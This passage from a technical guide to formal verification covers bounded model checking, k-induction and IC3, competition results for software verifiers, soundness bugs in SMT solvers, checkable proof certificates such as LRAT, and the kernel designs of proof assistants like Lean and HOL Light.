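*Bounded model checking* asks a SAT or SMT solver for a violation within k steps. Let I describe the initial states and T the transitions. The query is

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1), sk) ∧ (c > 3 in at least one of s0, …, sk)

For the monitor, the answer is unsat for every k. An unsat answer for k = 10 proves only that the first ten steps are safe. Three steps are enough to reach every reachable state of this monitor, but the query doesn't establish that. In a design with an 8-bit cycle counter, a search with k = 100 would miss a fault that appears when the counter wraps around after 256 cycles.

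In programs, the bound usually limits how many times each loop repeats. CBMC and ESBMC can add an *unwinding assertion*, a check that no run needs more repetitions than the bound allows. If a loop goes through a 100-element array and the bound is high enough, the check passes and the result covers all runs. The monitor's loop never ends, so the check fails at every bound. Time and memory also limit the method, since each step adds a copy of T to the query.

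### Proof by induction and IC3

A proof for runs of any length needs an argument about an arbitrary step. One-step induction checks that the property holds at the start and that no transition leads from a state with c ≤ 3 to a state with c > 3. The second check fails for the monitor. In the state (3, net), an unsafe flag raises c to 4, and the mode stays "net" because the code compares c only with 3. The monitor can never reach (3, net), but the induction step considers every state with c ≤ 3, including unreachable ones.

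*k-induction* assumes that the property held in k consecutive states and checks the next one. With k = 2, the solver looks for states that satisfy

c ≤ 3 in s0 and s1, T(s0, s1), T(s1, s2), c > 3 in s2

For c to exceed 3 in s2, s1 would have to be (3, net). But whenever the code raises c to 3, it also changes the mode to backup, so no state leads to (3, net) and the answer is unsat. Together with a check of the first two states of each run, this proves c ≤ 3 for all runs.

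A small change to the code can make k-induction fail. Suppose that a missing sensor reading leaves both c and the mode unchanged. A chain can then repeat the unreachable state (3, net) any number of times before c rises to 4, so no value of k works. Requiring all states in the chain to differ solves this problem. With this requirement, k-induction eventually proves or refutes every safety property of a finite system, but the k it needs may be far too large for the solver.

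The other remedy is to strengthen the invariant to "c ≤ 3, and c ≤ 2 in mode net", which excludes the state (3, net). This invariant holds at the start. From a state in mode net with c ≤ 2, an unsafe flag leads either to a state with c ≤ 2 or to (3, backup), and a safe flag resets c to 0. States in backup mode don't change. One-step induction therefore proves the stronger invariant, which implies c ≤ 3.

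*IC3*, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), searches for such invariants automatically. It builds a sequence of formulas F0, F1, …, Fk, where each Fi covers at least all states reachable in up to i steps (Goldberg, 2018, *Improving Convergence Rate Of IC3*). For the monitor, F0 contains only (0, net), and F1 can start as "c ≤ 3". The solver finds that (3, net) lies in F1 and leads to a violation. IC3 then checks whether a step from F0 can reach (3, net). It can't, so IC3 adds "c is not 3 or the mode is backup" to F1. Now no step leads out of F1, and the search ends with the same invariant as above.

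Each IC3 query covers a single step, so the queries stay smaller than in bounded model checking. In larger systems, IC3 tries to exclude many states at once and may have to collect thousands of facts. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) states that, for finite systems, IC3 always finishes and returns "true" exactly when the property holds in every reachable state. It may take a long time, and Goldberg notes that the basic algorithm can need more formulas than there are steps to the most distant reachable state. Hardware designers use IC3 widely, and *rIC3* (*The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, 2025) is a recent implementation.

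Programs with large or unlimited data often need *abstraction* as well. CPAchecker, for example, can track only selected facts about a program, such as whether c ≤ 2, instead of exact values. If the abstraction contains a run that reaches an error, the tool checks whether the real program can execute that run. If not, the tool adds a fact that rules the run out and tries again. This process may never end, because no algorithm can answer every question about programs with unlimited memory.

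### What each tool guarantees

| Tool | Input | Properties | Meaning of "no error found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Promela, a language for communicating processes | Assertions, deadlock, safety and liveness | All runs of the finite model, if the search finished without hitting its depth limit; memory-saving modes may miss states |
| TLC | TLA+, a mathematical language for system designs | Invariants, deadlock, liveness | All runs for the chosen sizes, such as three processes, apart from a tiny chance that two states share a fingerprint |
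| Apalache | TLA+ with type annotations | Mainly invariants | No violation within the chosen number of steps; all runs if the user supplies an inductive invariant |
| nuXmv | SMV, a language for hardware and other transition systems | Safety and liveness | All runs with decision diagrams, k-induction or IC3; a limited number of steps with bounded checking |
| CBMC | C | Assertions, memory errors, overflow | All inputs up to the loop bound; all runs if the unwinding assertions pass |
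| ESBMC | C, C++, Python and others | Assertions, memory errors, overflow | As for CBMC; all runs if k-induction succeeds |
| CPAchecker | C | Assertions, memory errors, overflow, termination | All runs with abstraction or induction; a limited number of steps with bounded checking |
| UPPAAL | Timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks | Safety and some liveness, with time limits | All runs and all clock values of the model, unless the user selects an approximation |
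| PRISM | Its own language for systems with random events | Probabilities and expected costs | A calculated number, with a possible numerical error |
| Storm | PRISM's language, JANI and others | Probabilities and expected costs | As for PRISM |

SPIN, TLC, Apalache, nuXmv, UPPAAL, PRISM and Storm check a model that someone has written, so users must trust that the model matches the deployed code. CBMC, ESBMC and CPAchecker avoid this assumption by analyzing the source code directly, but like program verifiers, they depend on the accuracy of a built-in description of the language and its libraries.

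PRISM and Storm suit questions such as whether the probability of losing both sensors within an hour is below one in a million. Their usual methods improve an estimate step by step and stop when it hardly changes, which can be too early. Suppose a system fails with probability 10^−7 in each hour, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. The chance that it eventually fails is 50%. A program that adds up the probability of failure hour by hour, and stops when an hour changes the total by less than one part in a million, would report about 8%. Both tools offer methods that bound this error or calculate with exact fractions, and a safety argument should rely on these methods.

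UPPAAL's clocks all advance at a steady rate, which suits deadlines and delays but not the physics of a braking car. Verifying a neural network that controls a vehicle in a closed loop requires other methods (see "How neural-network verifiers work").

### Results from SV-COMP 2026

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) runs verifiers on programs for which the organisers know the right answer. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks and 11 for Java on 1,731 tasks. The C tasks cover assertions, memory safety, freeing of memory, overflow, data races (conflicting memory access by parallel threads) and termination. Each run could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

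A tool earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 point for a correctly reported violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels 16 correct ones. A tool that guessed "correct" would gain points only if it were right more than 94% of the time. For many tasks, the tool must also supply evidence that a separate program can confirm ("Checkable proofs from SAT solvers, SMT solvers and model checkers").

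| Category | Winner | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: assertions | CPAchecker | 8,053 of 14,375 | 2 | 0 |
| C: memory safety | Symbiotic | 3,834 of 4,145 | 0 | 2 |
| C: concurrency | Deagle | 2,513 of 3,124 | 1 | 3 |
| C: overflow | UParalizer | 6,700 of 8,218 | 0 | 0 |
| C: termination | PROTON | 1,780 of 2,146 | 1 | 0 |
| C: software systems | Mopsa | 1,920 of 4,394 | 0 | 0 |
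| C: overall | UAutomizer | 16,550 of 36,402 | 7 | 3 |
| Java: overall | JBMC | 1,033 of 1,731 | 1 | 13 |

UAutomizer won the overall C ranking although CPAchecker, in second place, solved 21,632 tasks with four false alarms and no wrong proofs. The organisers adjust the scores so that large categories don't dominate, and UAutomizer did much better on termination and overflow. A user who only needs to check assertions would learn more from the first row of the table than from the overall ranking.

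Wrong proofs are rare among the leading C tools. UAutomizer produced three, along with nearly 12,000 correct ones, or about one wrong proof in 4,000. The competition's rules allow tools with more errors to place, and iekke took third in concurrency with 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs. Error rates are probably higher on unfamiliar code, because teams can run their tools on the competition's tasks beforehand and fix the bugs they find.

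The category "software systems" contains code from real projects, including Linux drivers, and its winner, Mopsa, solved only 44% of the tasks. Mopsa is an abstract interpreter, a tool that calculates a range of possible values for each variable, and it is much better at proofs than at finding counterexamples. Some industrial code remains hard to verify. In the detailed results of SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), the best score on 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from each other, was 71 out of a possible 1,014.

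CBMC took part without its developers' support and scored −1,690 on software systems. Across all C tasks, it gained 13,998 points from "correct" verdicts but lost 2,932 from reports of violations, so false alarms are its main problem. Infer, a static analyser from Meta that looks for likely bugs, scored −131,447 on assertions. It may well be useful to programmers, but its "no error" result does not prove that a program is free of errors.

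### Model checkers on neural-network code

The code that runs a network is ordinary C, so software verifiers can in principle check it, including its rounding errors. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers for most tasks because they had built the answer into the network or tried every possible 32-bit input. They used the SV-COMP 2024 versions of the tools and the competition's time and memory limits.

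| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes, and the tasks are public.

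Most of CBMC's false alarms came from mathematical functions such as tanh. CBMC had no exact description of these functions and let them return almost any number, so it reported violations that the real functions can't cause. A user can catch such an error by running the counterexample. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of these functions from a standard C library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354. But the same change raised PeSCo's wrong proofs from 10 to 27.

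Size is the greater obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks about single layers but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In two categories from the competition for neural-network verifiers, the averages were 3% and 0%, although these networks have only 64 to 512 neurons. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks about one type of network. Ten of the 16 were about the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide. For wider layers, ESBMC found some violations but no proofs. Every weight adds a floating-point multiplication, which takes a lot of computation to bit-blast.

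The researchers also ran older versions of ESBMC on the same tasks. The 2022 version gave 234 wrong proofs and the 2023 version gave 210. The cause was a bug in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, which nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), was released. k-induction itself is sound, so a user who trusted the published algorithm would still have received these wrong proofs. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version solved more tasks but gave 10 wrong proofs, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 tasks. SV-COMP 2026 had no format for the evidence behind a proof in its floating-point category, so outsiders would find it hard to detect a wrong proof there. A team that uses such a tool on network code should therefore run each new version on tasks with known answers before relying on it.

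## Checkable proofs from SAT solvers, SMT solvers and model checkers

ESBMC's wrong proofs looked exactly like its correct ones, and a solver's wrong unsat answers are just as hard to spot, so unsat answers need a certificate. Sat answers are easier to check because each comes with a solution, and SMT-COMP has a track for checking these solutions. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_LIA logic in the Model Validation Track* (2025) cover 4,158 queries about linear integer arithmetic. OpenSMT found 3,975 correct solutions and Yices2 found 3,870, and neither gave a wrong one.

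### How often solvers are wrong

Researchers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, a fuzzer that replaces operators in existing formulas with others of the same type. OpFuzz tested Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, for a year from September 2019. The developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, which here means wrong answers of either kind, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Of the soundness bugs, 27 were in CVC4 and the rest were in Z3. Well over half of the 819 bugs appeared with the solvers' default settings.

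*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reports another 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers. The fuzzer started from existing test formulas, none of which triggered any of the bugs. This helps explain how a solver can have an error score of zero at SMT-COMP and still give wrong answers elsewhere. Bitwuzla had an error score of zero in 2025, but Philipp found that version 0.9.1 misread certain local definitions and answered unsat for a formula with a solution.

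A more recent campaign, *Once4All* (2025), found four soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. The campaigns differ in length and method, so the lower count doesn't prove that solvers have improved. Of all the bugs Once4All found, 11 involved new or solver-specific theories that older fuzzers could not test.

One of these newer theories is finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime. Verifiers for zero-knowledge programs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, depend on it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a query for two numbers with 2·w0 + w1 = 4. One solution is w0 = 2 and w1 = 0, but cvc5 returned unsat. Its code treated w0 and w1 as binary digits, which would make the sum at most 3. Nothing in the query limited them to 0 and 1, and the code checked for that limit only after it had reached its conclusion.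 The fix moved six lines and became part of cvc5 in February 2026. Until then, two verifiers that use this part of cvc5, Picus and NAVe, could have reported a faulty program as safe.

Philipp found a similar error in z3's theory of finite sets. The query described a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} where B contains 0 and B ∪ B has four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies these constraints, but z3 returned unsat in its default configuration.

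### Proofs from SAT solvers

A SAT solver already produces most of a proof while it works, because each clause it learns follows from earlier ones. To create a certificate, it writes these clauses to a file. Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With x written as 1, y as 2 and "not" as a minus sign, the certificate in the LRAT format has two lines:

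```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of x alone. The numbers after the first zero, called *hints*, identify the clauses that justify the step. The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2, so x must be true. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty. Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 4. An empty clause cannot be satisfied, so the formula has no solution.

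DRAT is an older format without hints, in which the same proof reads `1 0` and `0`. It is easier for a solver to write, but the checker has to search for the clauses that justify each step. An LRAT checker only follows the hints, so it can be small enough to verify. Both formats let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs. They also let it add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one afterwards. Solvers add such clauses to exclude symmetric copies of a case.

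The main track of the SAT competition has required proofs since 2016, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026). A solver that writes proofs only in the DRAT format needs a separate step to convert them to LRAT, but some solvers, including CaDiCaL, write LRAT directly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking CaDiCaL's LRAT proofs can take less time than finding them.

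A *formally verified checker* comes with a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. Examples are cake_lpr, lrat_isa and the LRAT checker in Lean's standard library. Unverified checkers can have bugs, just as solvers can. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used unverified checker, reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it mistakes variable 10, written as 010, for variable 8 and accepts a "proof" that a formula with a solution has none. The LRAT checker that comes with drat-trim accepts an empty clause with no hints.

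The theorem about a verified checker may also not cover the message the checker prints. In one test, Philipp swapped the calls that end his checker with success or failure. The altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. He then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit call, but the code that prints the message is still trusted without proof.

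In the GRAT tool chain, an unverified program called gratgen prepares the proof and a verified one, gratchk, checks it. Both can print "VERIFIED", but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) warns that only gratchk's message counts. Some projects also extend DRAT with "trusted additions", clauses that the checker accepts without proof. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) uses them for clauses that a program outside the solver adds during an exhaustive search, so anyone relying on such a certificate must also trust that program.

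Proofs can be very large, although most are manageable. Philipp checked 206 LRAT proofs totaling 21 GB, the largest of which was 4.6 GB. On the larger proofs, his verified checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker he tested and about eight times faster than cake_lpr. However, cake_lpr gives a stronger guarantee, because its verification covers the machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler being correct.

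Mathematical problems produce the largest certificates. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, repeated the computation behind a theorem in geometry, the empty-hexagon problem, and this generated 174 TB of certificates. His tool checks each certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the file, and it turns the result into a theorem in Lean. The tool needed less than 4 GB of memory for a certificate of around 500 GB. It is slower than lrat_isa, taking about 15 times as much processor time to import a 276 MB certificate. Anyone who wants to repeat such a check must also run the solver again, because the certificate is not kept.

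### Proofs from SMT solvers

An SMT proof must also justify the steps that involve numbers, arrays or other data. The example in "How a solver reaches an answer" had the constraints x ≥ 1 (A), y ≥ x (B), and x ≤ 0 (C) or y ≤ 0 (D). A complete proof that they conflict has six steps:

| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Input |
| 2 | B | Input |
| 3 | C or D | Input |
| 4 | not A or not C | Adding x ≥ 1 and 0 ≥ x gives 0 ≥ 1 |
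| 5 | not A or not B or not D | Adding x ≥ 1, y ≥ x and 0 ≥ y gives 0 ≥ 1 |
| 6 | Empty clause | Hints 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 |

Steps 4 and 5 take only addition to check, and step 6 works as in LRAT.

Real proofs are much longer because a solver rewrites the query before it starts to search. It simplifies terms, introduces new symbols and substitutes values into quantified statements, and each of these changes needs its own justification. cvc5 has a proof format called CPC with more than 662 rules, as *Lean-SMT* (2025) reports. Lean-SMT, the tool that the paper presents, translates such proofs into Lean but supports only around 200 of the rules. Alethe, another format, is simpler in structure, with a list of assumptions followed by steps that end in the empty clause. *PICID* (2025) describes its main checker, Carcara, as mature and widely used but not formally verified. The main ways to check an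 SMT proof are:

| Proof | Checker | Formally verified? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alethe | Carcara | No | Skips some steps |
| Alethe | Isabelle/HOL | Yes, by its kernel | Slower than a dedicated checker |
| Alethe | Rocq or Lambdapi | Yes, by their kernels | Part of the rules |
| CPC | Ethos | No | Users must also trust the definitions of the rules |
| CPC | Lean, through Lean-SMT | Yes, by its kernel | About 30% of the rules |
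| Philipp's format, from a modified z3 | Two checkers | Yes | No strings or array theory |
| LRAT, after bit-blasting | Lean's bv_decide | Yes, but relies on Lean's compiler | Bit-vectors |

Bitwuzla and Yices2, which solved the most bit-vector queries at SMT-COMP 2025, could not output proofs up to that year. A user who needs proofs about machine integers must either use a slower solver that does or use a verified bit-blaster, so that a SAT solver can produce the proof. Philipp built a verified bit-blaster for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, but it supports only the usual rounding mode for floating-point numbers.

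The SMT-COMP 2026 rules by Winterer and colleagues list five tracks. One checks solutions to satisfiable queries, but none checks proofs of unsatisfiability. The competition had an exhibition proof track in 2022, according to *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees* (2024).

Lean's bv_decide competed in 2025. For one bit-vector query, the SMT-LIB database lists 480.6 seconds for bv_decide, 123.8 seconds for a version without kernel checking and 1.8 seconds for Bitwuzla. Kernel checking accounts for most of bv_decide's time on this query. But the answer was sat, so these times don't include checking an unsat proof, and one query is weak evidence of average performance.

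Philipp's results are the best evidence that full checking can work for a program verifier. He had Verus verify 20 Rust packages with a modified z3 that writes certificates, and his checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries. Checking took 1,345 seconds and verification took 1,405 seconds, but one package, the SMT checker, accounts for 1,291 seconds of the verification time. For the other 19 packages together, checking took about five times as long as verification. Philipp's group wrote all 20 packages and designed the format to cover them, so the 100% success rate may not carry over to other code.

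Many tools accept a solver's answer without checking a proof. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose functions that would show that a controlled system, such as a robot, is safe or stable. Each function must meet several conditions, and for each condition the pipeline accepts either an unsat answer from an SMT solver or a proof checked by Lean's kernel. In the paper's running example, three of the four conditions rest on unsat answers alone. The final "verified" result is therefore no more trustworthy than the solvers, even though one condition has a kernel-checked proof.

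### Invariants as certificates

When a model checker proves a safety property, an inductive invariant can serve as the certificate. For the braking monitor, this is "c ≤ 3, and c ≤ 2 in mode net". With I for the initial states, T for the transitions and Inv for the invariant, the checker sends three queries to a solver:

- I(s) and not Inv(s): does the invariant fail in an initial state?
- Inv(s), T(s, t) and not Inv(t): can a step lead out of the invariant?
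- Inv(s) and c > 3 in s: does the invariant allow a violation?

If all three answers are unsat, c ≤ 3 holds in every run. The invariant can come from IC3, a person or a language model, since a wrong one fails at least one query. This check would have exposed ESBMC's wrong proofs, because no inductive invariant exists for a false property. The solver that answers the queries could also be wrong, so a careful user asks it for proofs.

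In hardware model checking, the certificate is often a second circuit. Model checkers simplify a circuit before they analyse it, and k-induction reasons about several steps at once, so the result may not yield a simple invariant for the original circuit. The second circuit reproduces the original's behaviour but has extra memory, for instance to store the previous state, and one-step induction is enough to prove its property. A checker uses SAT queries to confirm that the two circuits correspond and that the induction holds. The SAT solver can support each unsat answer with a DRAT or LRAT proof.

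Many software verifiers express the search for an invariant as *constrained Horn clauses* (CHCs), which are the three conditions above with Inv unknown. A CHC solver looks for a formula for Inv that satisfies the conditions. A "sat" result means that an invariant exists, and the solution, called a model, is the certificate. To check it, a script from CHC-COMP (2025), the yearly competition for CHC solvers, inserts the formula into the conditions and writes a single SMT query, which must be unsat for the check to pass.

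Ernst, Morales and Bajczi (2025), in *CHC-COMP 2025 Extended Report*, list how many solutions three SMT solvers could confirm:

| CHC solver | Solutions | Confirmed by Z3 | Confirmed by cvc5 | Confirmed by Princess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 3,893 | 3,365 | 140 | 2,878 |
| Golem | 1,457 | 1,457 | 1,365 | 1,091 |
| Theta | 653 | 615 | 641 | 563 |

The figure of 140 probably comes from a problem in the tool chain. The other figures show that a solution can be harder to check than one might expect, since even Z3 left 14% of Eldarica's solutions unconfirmed. Those solutions are not necessarily wrong, because SMT solvers often fail to reach an answer when an invariant contains quantifiers or non-linear arithmetic.

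In 2026, the check became a regular track of the competition. Bajzi and Britikov (2026) write that a solution earns points only if at least one SMT solver confirms it. They also report about 20 tasks on which equal numbers of solvers answered sat and unsat, so some solvers must be wrong. In *PyCHC*, Becchi, Blicha and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on several versions of Eldarica, Golem and Spacer (the CHC solver inside Z3) and found several issues. The opposite answer, that no invariant exists, was harder to check. *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees* states that no checker for proofs of this answer existed in 2024.

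### Witnesses for C programs

SV-COMP calls its certificates *witnesses*. A correctness witness lists invariants at points in the program, usually loops, and a violation witness describes a path to the error. A separate tool, the *validator*, reads the program and the witness and either confirms the witness, refutes it or reaches no verdict. In categories that require witnesses, a correct answer earns no points unless at least one validator confirms the witness.

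SV-COMP 2026 used 16 validators for C and 3 for Java. Beyer and Strejček rank the validators for C by score, and the table shows the top three for each kind of witness in the current formats.

| Validator | Witnesses | Decided | Wrongly confirmed | Wrongly refuted | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 105,754 correctness | 74,061 | 11 | 0 | 810 |
| CPAchecker | 105,754 correctness | 73,398 | 2 | 16 | 380 |
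| Goblint | 105,754 correctness | 52,863 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Witch | 32,303 violation | 19,229 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| CPAchecker | 32,303 violation | 23,916 | 8 | 131 | 86 |
| Theta | 32,303 violation | 539 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The error counts are estimates because the right verdict is unknown for most witnesses. In those cases, the organisers use the majority verdict if at least 75% of the validators that reached a verdict agree on it, so a wrong verdict with that much agreement would count as correct.

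Validating a witness is also very different from running an LRAT checker, although the idea is similar. A validator has to handle the whole C language, and the validators UAutomizer and CPAchecker are large verifiers that also took part in the main competition. A confirmed witness means that two complex programs agree, which is useful but leaves far more to trust than a small verified checker does. Validation also used a lot of processor time, eight years across the competition compared with nine for verification.

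Many correct answers also remain unconfirmed. In the assertions category, ESBMC gave 2,456 correct answers that no validator could confirm, about a quarter of its correct answers there. Validators have five minutes to check a correctness witness, a third of the time the verifier had, so the verifier needs to supply invariants that make the proof much easier.

SV-COMP 2026 had no correctness witnesses for floating-point code, memory safety or data races, nor for assertions in its categories on arrays and heap data, so verifiers could not submit evidence of correctness for any of these. It accepted correctness witnesses for termination and some properties of parallel programs only as a trial that didn't affect the score.

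### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a particular formula has no solution, but that formula may differ from the solver's input. Philipp found this problem in Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces proofs. An SMT script can add constraints temporarily and remove them later, but Sundance ignored the removal. It returned unsat for a script whose only contradiction was in the removed part. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because the constraints Sundance had collected did contradict each other. To prevent this, the checker must read the original script itself and compare it with the formula the proof refutes.

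Errors in the translation from program to formula can also go undetected. Philipp's tools recompute the last step of Verus's translation for every query, but they do not check the earlier steps. He knows of three bugs in those steps that let a programmer "prove" a false postcondition with ordinary code. In each case, z3 correctly returns unsat and the certificate passes every check.

For mathematical problems, Szeider's remedy is to write the translation in Lean and prove there that an unsat answer implies the intended theorem. An error in the translation then makes the proof fail. Doing the same for C or Rust would require a formal definition of the language and a proof about the verifier's front end, which most tools lack.

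Even then, people have to judge whether the specification is right. The certificate for the braking monitor proves that c never exceeds 3. If the car needs the backup after two unsafe commands instead of three, the monitor is too slow even though the certificate is valid.

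## Proof assistants and their kernels

An LRAT certificate shows that one formula has no solution. Many important claims, such as that a compiler translates every program correctly, don't fit into a single formula of this kind. Proof assistants can handle them because a proof may use induction, real numbers and any earlier theorem. Using one is laborious, because a person or an AI system has to supply the proof.

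### From a statement to an accepted theorem

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a function `Nat.succ`, which adds 1. It defines addition with two equations:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Here are two theorems about addition, with their proofs:

```
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl

theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
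```

The first proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works when both sides are the same once Lean has computed them. Here, the first equation turns n + 0 into n. `rfl` doesn't work for 0 + n = n, because neither equation applies while n is unknown.

The second theorem therefore needs induction. The lines after `by` are tactics, which split the proof into two cases. For n = 0, the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first equation. For n = k + 1, the induction hypothesis `ih` is 0 + k = k, and the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The left side computes to (0 + k) + 1 by the second equation, and this equals k + 1 by `ih`. Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number instead of the second, so there 0 + n = n holds by computation and n + 0 = n needs induction.

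The tactics produce a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's core language. Without type annotations, it looks roughly like this:

```
Nat.rec rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

`Nat.rec` is the induction principle, and the next two items are the proofs of the two cases. In the core language, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, just as 5 is a term of type `Nat`. The kernel computes the type of the whole term and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement. If a faulty tactic used `rfl` as the proof of the second case, the kernel would reduce 0 + (k + 1) to (0 + k) + 1, be unable to reduce it further, and reject the term.

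Lean translates the user's text into a core language before the kernel checks it, a step called elaboration. The kernel can be small because the core language is much simpler, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains. AI systems can write the tactics too, as they did for most of the SymCrypt proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which translation tools turn cryptographic Rust code into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.

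### Two kernel designs

The LCF design takes its name from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner's group developed in the 1970s. Milner's previous system had stored every proof in full and kept running out of memory. He solved this by storing only the theorems (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*). He made `thm`, the type of theorems, an *abstract data type*, which means that other code can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. Each function is an inference rule. For instance, one takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. The type checker of the programming language, ML, rejects any program that builds a theorem in another way.

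HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle still use this design. HOL Light has only ten primitive inference rules, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024). Its tactics lie outside the kernel. A tactic takes a goal and returns simpler goals, along with a function that should turn proofs of those into a proof of the original. If that function is faulty, it may fail or return the wrong theorem, but it can't return a false one, because it can only create theorems with the kernel's rules.

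Rocq and Lean follow the proof-term design, in which the kernel type-checks a stored term. Agda follows it only partly. One participant in *Small Kernel*, a December 2019 mailing-list thread, writes that Agda has no core language, so its users have to trust much more of the type checker.

Storing the term matters to anyone who distrusts the proof assistant. Barendregt and Wiedijk formulated the *de Bruijn criterion*, which a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proofs. Several people have written such programs for Lean's terms ("Errors in proof-assistant kernels and the use of independent checkers"). An LCF system normally keeps only the theorem. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, concedes that a sceptic must then trust the kernel. Rerunning the proof script doesn't help much, since it uses the same kernel. A modified HOL Light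 avoids this problem by recording its inference steps and exporting them in the OpenTheory format.

Paulson, who prefers the LCF design, adds that neither design helps a reader understand the proof. He wants readable proof scripts, partly because a wrong definition often shows up as an unexpected step in a proof.

In the LCF design, large proofs can require trust in code outside the kernel. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) examined Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The main text took about 1.3 billion HOL Light inference steps. Another part, some 23,000 inequalities, took 5,000 hours of processing in around 600 parallel sessions. HOL Light had no stored proofs to pass between sessions, so a special routine checked that the sessions were compatible and then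 treated the inequalities as an axiom. The proof also assumed a classification of graphs from Isabelle/HOL. The final theorem therefore states that the Kepler conjecture holds if these two results do, and a reader has to trust the routine and the export from Isabelle as well as the kernels.

The proof-term design also tends to make the kernel larger. To keep terms short, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) let the kernel compute, so `rfl` can prove 2 + 2 = 4 without recording any steps. The kernel then needs an evaluator for recursive functions and rules that prevent people from defining functions that never end. HOL Light leaves almost all computation to code outside the kernel, and its kernel is a single file of about 500 lines. In Dvořák's forum thread *Trusted codebase size* (2025), Floris van Doorn tentatively put Lean's kernel at 20,000 lines and the independent checkers at 6,000 to 8,000.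 An undated thread, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites 18,000 lines for Rocq. These counts are rough, and it is hard to say exactly which files belong to the trusted code, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a factor of almost 40 between HOL Light and Lean.

ACL2 and PVS require a different kind of trust. ACL2 has no small kernel, according to the comparison in Wikipedia's *Proof assistant*. Its prover is a large Lisp program, and confidence in it comes from its developers' care and decades of industrial use. PVS builds all proofs from a fixed set of steps, so a user's script can't introduce an error of its own. But some of those steps are whole decision procedures, which users must trust much as they would an SMT solver.

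### How the systems compare

| System | Logic | Standard axioms | Automation | Running the programs | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
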